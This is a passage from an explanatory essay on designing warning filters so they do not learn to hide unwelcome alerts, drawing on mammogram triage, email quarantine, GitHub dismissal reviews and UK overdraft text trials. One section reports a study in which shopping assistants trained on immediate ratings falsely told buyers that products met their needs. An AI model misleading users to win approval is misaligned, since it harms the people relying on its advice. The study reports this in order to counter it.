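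The protection depends on putting each warning in the right category. Greptile does not explain who or what decides that a bug is critical. If a language model decides, the choice may not be reliable, since the severity scores Greptile once got from a model were almost random. Some comments also fit neither list, such as Greptile's example of a suggestion to add error handling, which could be a matter of taste or could prevent the loss of a customer's payment. If the software classes such suggestions as a matter of taste, a team can suppress them by ignoring three.

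Microsoft's *Secure by default* describes similar protection in an email service, which quarantines malware and "high confidence phishing" even if the recipient has marked the sender as safe or an administrator has put the sender on an allowed list. Microsoft decided that these lists were too broad and did more harm than good. It also found that people were 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine. Few legitimate messages end up in the high-confidence category, so the company can be strict. The protection does not cover phishing messages detected with lower confidence.

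The safest rule for ambiguous warnings is therefore to protect them from the filter until someone other than the recipient has judged a sample. This means recipients see more warnings, and every team has a reason to call its own warnings critical. If the protected category grows to half of all warnings, it brings back the overload the filter was meant to relieve. The designer can limit the category's size and remove any kind of warning that experts repeatedly find invalid.

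### A required minimum detection rate

A designer can instead set the share of valid warnings that the filter must show, and hide only as many warnings as that allows. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, tried this on breast screening, where the aim was to clear some mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Their method has four steps:

1. A model scores each image from 0 to 1, with higher scores for likelier cancers. Each case takes its highest image score, so the system clears a case only if every image falls below the cut-off.
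2. Before each round of training, the software sets a provisional cut-off on separate images. It chooses the highest one that gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of the images below it show cancer.
3. Training penalises the model for any cancer image that scores below the cut-off or only slightly above it.
4. After training, the researchers choose a final cut-off on a fifth of the cases and test it on the rest.

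If *c* is the provisional cut-off and *p* is the score of a cancer image, the penalty is:

penalty = max(0, *c* + 0.1 − *p*)

With a cut-off of 0.2, a cancer that scores 0.35 adds no penalty, one that scores 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.05, and one that scores 0.1 adds 0.2. The model therefore learns to score cancers well above the cut-off, below which nobody would look at them.

| Test cases | Cleared while finding at least 98% of cancers | Cleared while finding at least 95% of cancers |
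|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| United States and Australia | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, with a model trained on the other set | 13.0% | 19.9% |

A model with ordinary training reached neither target on the Newfoundland cases. On the American and Australian cases, it reached the 98 per cent target but cleared only 7 per cent of cases. Shafie and colleagues' model ranked those cases slightly worse overall than the alternatives did, yet it cleared the most at both targets. A buyer who compares filters by overall accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one.

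The published figures imply that the stricter Newfoundland test cleared about 947 cases, including one of the 119 cancers. Shafie and colleagues calculate with 99 per cent confidence that no more than 0.70 per cent of cleared cases are cancers. At that limit, between six and seven of the 947 would be cancers, or roughly 6 per cent of the 119. The model met its 98 per cent target on these cases, but 119 cancers are too few to guarantee it would do so again.

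Choosing a cut-off to meet a strict target also requires enough valid examples. Only 30 cancers in the Newfoundland data were available for this. Missing one would have put the detection rate below 97 per cent, so the cut-off had to catch all 30.

Under the stricter target, radiologists must still read more than 80 per cent of cases. The drug-warning filter in Utah could hide a far larger share of warnings, but its target covered only those that clinicians had acted on. The mammogram study instead relied on laboratory tests to confirm cancers, and counted Newfoundland cases as normal only if no cancer appeared for at least two years. A designer who copies the method should set a separate target for unwelcome warnings and check that the filter meets it wherever it is installed. The model trained elsewhere, for example, needed a new cut-off based on Newfoundland cases.

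### Suppressions that expire

When a suppression has an end date, anyone who wants to keep it has to justify it again. Without an end date, it can last for years, as most of the exclusions in the Sigma security rules did. Microsoft normally gives exceptions for blocked domains, email addresses, files and links 30 days. During that time its system learns from them, then removes or extends them.

*Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries* (SehrishKhan, 2024) describes another option at Microsoft, which removes an exception 45 days after its last use. An exception counts as used when the filter classifies something as malicious and the exception applies. This removes exceptions that nobody needs, but one that regularly lets malicious messages through would never expire. A suppression should not last longer just because it hides many warnings.

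Expiry can also be a nuisance. In the forum thread *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, an administrator complains that every 45 days people stop receiving emails from DocuSign, a service for signing documents. The administrator then has to release the emails and create the exception again.

Letting a suppression expire is not enough to protect unwelcome warnings if the recipient's dismissals can restore it. Managers in the 400-warning example dismiss 77.5 per cent of unwelcome warnings. If three dismissals in a row restore a suppression, and each dismissal is independent of the others, the first three unwelcome warnings after it expires will restore it 47 per cent of the time. Someone other than the recipient should judge a new sample of warnings before the suppression resumes.

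### Outcomes and later feedback

The most direct way to stop a filter from learning people's aversion to warnings is to train it on what happened instead of how people reacted. A forecast of delay is labeled "valid" if the project finishes late, or if an expert concludes that it would have finished late without the manager's response. Dismissals can still help the filter choose when to show the forecast. However, outcomes are slow to arrive and scarce, since a two-year project provides only one final outcome. Until they arrive, designers can use a small set of expert labels to correct a larger set of reactions, as the researchers did with comments on software changes.

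People can also give feedback once they know the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI assistants that advised shoppers. In ordinary preference training, a rater judges the advice before knowing whether the purchase will turn out well, so an assistant can improve its ratings by raising false hopes. *RLHS* simulated the purchase and its result before asking for the rating. The simulation did not depend on what the assistant had said about the product, so exaggerating could not improve the result.

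In training, language models acted as the raters and generated the outcomes. In one example, a shopper wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer was 8K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed two of them were, while the assistant trained with hindsight said none were.

The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

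| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The two assistants' ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so a maker who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant.

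For warnings, this means asking managers at the end of a project which ones they would have wanted. The list has to include the hidden warnings, because managers can't regret missing a warning they still haven't seen. The shopping study had a similar gap, since people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. Outcomes can also distort ratings, as in the experiment where a bad result lowered cancer patients' opinion of both doctors. Asking whether a particular warning would have helped is therefore better than asking about overall satisfaction.

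Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, which are common in projects. The maker of an AI assistant could combine hindsight ratings with a penalty for leaving out valid warnings.

### A second recipient

If one person has reasons to avoid a warning, the system can send it to someone who does not. Under the rules in GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal*, programmers on the software-hosting site must ask before dismissing a security warning. An owner or security manager can approve or deny the request, and the warning stays open if it is denied. GitHub's *You can now require reviews before closing Dependabot alerts* (2025) announced the same option for a tool that reports vulnerabilities, partly to prevent accidental and unauthorised dismissals. At Defra, Britain's environment department, programmers must give a reason and get approval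 to publish code in which the scanner has found a secret, such as a password, according to the department's *Resolving GitHub security alerts*.

GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for secret scanning* warns that requiring approval can cause friction and that organisations need enough reviewers. Requests expire after a week, and the programmer must then submit them again. A reviewer with too many requests may approve them all without reading them, and one who shares responsibility for the problem may be just as reluctant to hear the warning. The best reviewer knows enough to judge the warning, has the authority to act and had no part in the original decision. If a warning concerns a private matter, such as a person's own test results, that person must consent before a reviewer sees it.

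### Do people who never asked for warnings benefit?

Several of these remedies keep showing people warnings they did not request. British banks provided an unusually large test of whether this helps. By early 2015, only 3 to 8 per cent of customers had signed up for text messages about overdrafts. Regulators then considered having the banks enrol everyone, with the right to opt out.

Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018), in *Sending out an SMS*, studied two banks that had already begun to do this. Automatic enrolment reduced unarranged overdraft charges by 25 per cent and failed payment charges by 21 to 24 per cent. People who rarely paid charges avoided as much as half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs.

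Britain's Financial Conduct Authority then ran randomised trials with two large banks and more than a million customers between November 2017 and April 2018. *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports the average change in monthly charges per customer, including customers who paid none.

| Warning | Customers | Change in monthly charges |
|---|---|---|
| An unarranged overdraft has begun or a payment is about to fail, with a deadline for adding money | With an arranged overdraft | £0.39 less (3.7%) |
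| The same | Without an arranged overdraft | £0.46 less (18%) |
| An arranged overdraft has begun | With an arranged overdraft | £0.28 less (2.7%) at one bank; £0.45 less (7.3%) at the other, which added further warnings as the debt grew |
| The arranged overdraft is near its limit | With an arranged overdraft | No clear change |
| The balance is below £100 | Without an arranged overdraft | £0.20 less (4.6%) at one bank, no clear change at the other |
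| The balance is below £100 | Without any overdraft | No clear change |

The 3.7 per cent in the first row is small because these customers also paid for arranged overdrafts, which the warning did not affect. Their charges for unarranged borrowing fell by 13 per cent. Part of the saving came from people adding money within the one-day grace period.

So people who do not ask for warnings can benefit from them. Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) later analysed the trials in *Sending out an SMS* and estimated the saving across the whole market at £170 million to £240 million a year. But the trials left out anyone who had refused texts or emails from the bank. The results are for people who had never signed up, many of whom had probably not got round to it. Someone who has seen a warning and rejected it may respond differently.

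The people who opted out during the trials are closer to that case. At the bank where customers could opt out by replying "NO" to a text, 7 to 10 per cent did, compared with fewer than 2 per cent at the bank where they had to change their settings. Among customers with arranged overdrafts, those who opted out had previously paid more in overdraft charges than those who stayed in (£8.83 a month against £5.40 at the first bank). They had also logged in to mobile banking more often (18 times a month against 12), which suggests that the ostrich effect does not explain their choice. In a survey, 67 to 79 per cent of those who opted out said the warnings were not useful, and many said they already used online or mobile banking. The other 21 to 33 per cent gave reasons such as irritation, anxiety, embarrassment or too many messages. Most people who opted out therefore seem to have done so because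 they already knew what the warnings told them, while a smaller group may have been averse to the warnings.

### Pairing bad news with an action

The overdraft warnings that worked best told people what to do and by when. This fits the survey in which far more people wanted a genetic test when a treatment existed. A forecast of delay could likewise include a step the manager can take this week, such as asking for another engineer before Friday's staffing meeting.

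However, the trials do not show how much of the benefit came from the deadline. The warnings with deadlines were also more accurate, because they reported something that had already happened or was about to. In earlier data on customers without an arranged overdraft, only 12 to 14 per cent of falls below £100 led to an overdraft. People may have ignored the early warnings because most were needless. Grubb and colleagues also caution that early warnings could have a worthwhile effect that the trials did not detect.

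Pairing warnings with actions can fail if designers drop warnings that have no remedy. A manager who can do nothing about a delay may still need to tell customers about it. The suggested action also has to be realistic, or the recipient will dismiss the warning along with the advice.

### Preferences stated in advance

People can decide which warnings they want before there is any bad news to avoid. At the start of a project, the company could ask the manager how long a predicted delay must be to justify interrupting them, and whether they want shorter delays listed in a weekly summary. Those answers apply even if the manager later dismisses the forecasts.

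The overdraft trials suggest that few people will change their warning settings, so the default determines what nearly everyone receives. When one bank emailed customers to suggest setting up a low-balance warning, 9.1 per cent did so. Among customers the banks had enrolled automatically, no more than 0.5 per cent changed the balance that triggered the warning.

Those who did choose often disagreed with the designers. Among customers with no overdraft, 40 per cent chose a £10 trigger, the most popular option, compared with the researchers' £100. This may mean that people want fewer early warnings, or that they underestimate how soon they need them. Preferences can also go out of date, so the company should ask again when a project or role changes.

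### Will more warnings bring back fatigue?

Restoring hidden warnings can make people pay less attention to the rest. The overdraft trials are somewhat reassuring, since 86 to 91 per cent of surveyed recipients said the number of messages was about right and no more than 5 per cent said they got too many. But a bank customer receives far fewer warnings than a nurse or security analyst.

In busier settings, designers need to reduce the number of warnings each person sees by removing those that experts have found worthless, merging duplicates and sending some to other people. A fixed daily limit is riskier because, on a day with 30 valid warnings, a limit of 20 hides at least ten of them.

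People who expect a warning may keep a less careful watch themselves, so hiding it later could leave them worse off than if they had never had one. The evidence for this is weak. At one bank, customers with an arranged overdraft who had been enrolled in a low-balance warning were about 2 per cent more likely at any given time to let their balance fall below the trigger for the first time. But enrolled customers of the same bank without an arranged overdraft were about 3 per cent less likely to do so, and the other bank's customers showed no clear change.

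### The right not to know

People sometimes have good reasons to refuse information, and geneticists have long debated whether patients should be able to. A laboratory that reads a patient's genes to explain one illness may discover an unrelated risk, such as a variant that often causes cancer. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories look for a list of serious, treatable risks and report them whatever the patient's preferences. It argued that the duty to prevent harm outweighed concerns about autonomy. Critics objected that patients had a right to decline, and in 2014 the college changed its advice to let them opt out before the test.

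The case for telling patients was strongest for risks they could reduce, and weaker for conditions with no treatment. Relatives complicated the decision, because they might share the variant and have no other way to find out about it.

Under the revised policy, patients who don't want certain results have to learn what kinds are possible and then refuse them before knowing whether there is bad news. Someone who closes a warning during a busy morning hasn't made that choice, so a filter should not infer a refusal from a pattern of closed messages. It can respect the right not to know by offering a clear way to refuse a category of warnings, explaining what the person may miss, and making the refusal easy to reverse.

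### Who bears the harm

Overruling a dismissal can also be paternalistic. An adult who understands overdraft charges may reasonably prefer paying them to getting text messages. In the British survey, 69 to 78 per cent of recipients thought banks should enrol people automatically, but 21 to 28 per cent preferred to sign up themselves. Automatic enrolment with an easy opt-out is mildly paternalistic, because people can ignore the messages or stop them.

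This objection is much weaker when the mistake harms someone else. A doctor, for example, has no personal right to avoid a warning about a patient's kidneys.

| Who bears the harm | Example | What the recipient may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recipient | A bank customer ignores an overdraft warning | Everything, including whether to receive the warning, after a clear explanation |
| The recipient and others | An employee trusts a phishing email that also exposes colleagues | Timing and format, but not whether serious warnings appear |
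| Mainly a patient, customer or the public | A doctor dismisses a warning about a dangerous dose | Timing and format within safe limits, with another person checking serious dismissals |

It is sometimes unclear who would be harmed by a hidden warning. Overdraft charges may fall on a partner who shares the account, and if a project is late, the manager may lose a bonus and the company a contract. In these cases, the people who might be harmed should have a say in the rule.

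### A design for the 400 warnings

In the invented company, managers receive 300 routine warnings a month, of which 120 are valid, and 100 unwelcome forecasts, of which 70 are valid. The original filter hid all the forecasts. Since the company bears most of the cost of a late project, it could replace that filter with the following design:

1. **Protect the forecasts.** Managers can choose when forecasts arrive and can have them grouped by project, but cannot switch them off. Each forecast suggests a step for that week where there is one.
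2. **Use dismissals to find candidates for hiding.** Suppose 130 of the routine warnings are reminders about paperwork for finished projects. Managers dismiss 88 per cent of these and 42 per cent of the other routine warnings.
3. **Check the candidates.** An expert judges a random sample of 150 past reminders and finds five valid. The company can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 7 per cent of such reminders are valid.
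4. **Hide most of them.** The filter hides 117 of the 130 reminders. It picks the other 13 at random and shows them to managers, and an expert judges those 13 too.
5. **Forward dismissed forecasts.** The finance director gets a weekly list of forecasts that managers dismissed, about 18 a week.
6. **Set an end date.** The suppression of reminders lasts 90 days and resumes only if a new sample supports it.

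If four of the 130 reminders are in fact valid, the monthly results would be:

| | No filter | Original filter | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown to managers | 400 | 300 | 283 |
| Valid warnings hidden | 0 | 70 | About 4 |
| Overall miss rate | 0% | 37% | 1.9% |
| Miss rate for unwelcome warnings | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of shown warnings that are valid | 47.5% | 40% | 66% |

If 7 per cent of the reminders were valid, the highest share consistent with the expert's sample, the overall miss rate would be about 4 per cent.

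Managers would act on about 114 valid warnings a month, compared with 96 under the original filter and 117 with no filter. They would still dismiss 49 valid forecasts, but these would now reach the finance director. If the director acted on half of them, the total would rise to about 139. The director would have to read about 78 forecasts a month, of which 28 or 29 would be invalid.

The result depends heavily on finding a group of nearly worthless warnings. Suppose the company found no such group, and 40 per cent of every kind of routine warning was valid. With a 5 per cent limit on the overall miss rate, it could hide only about 24 warnings a month, a reduction of 6 per cent. To reduce the number further, it would need a better detector or more people to read the warnings.
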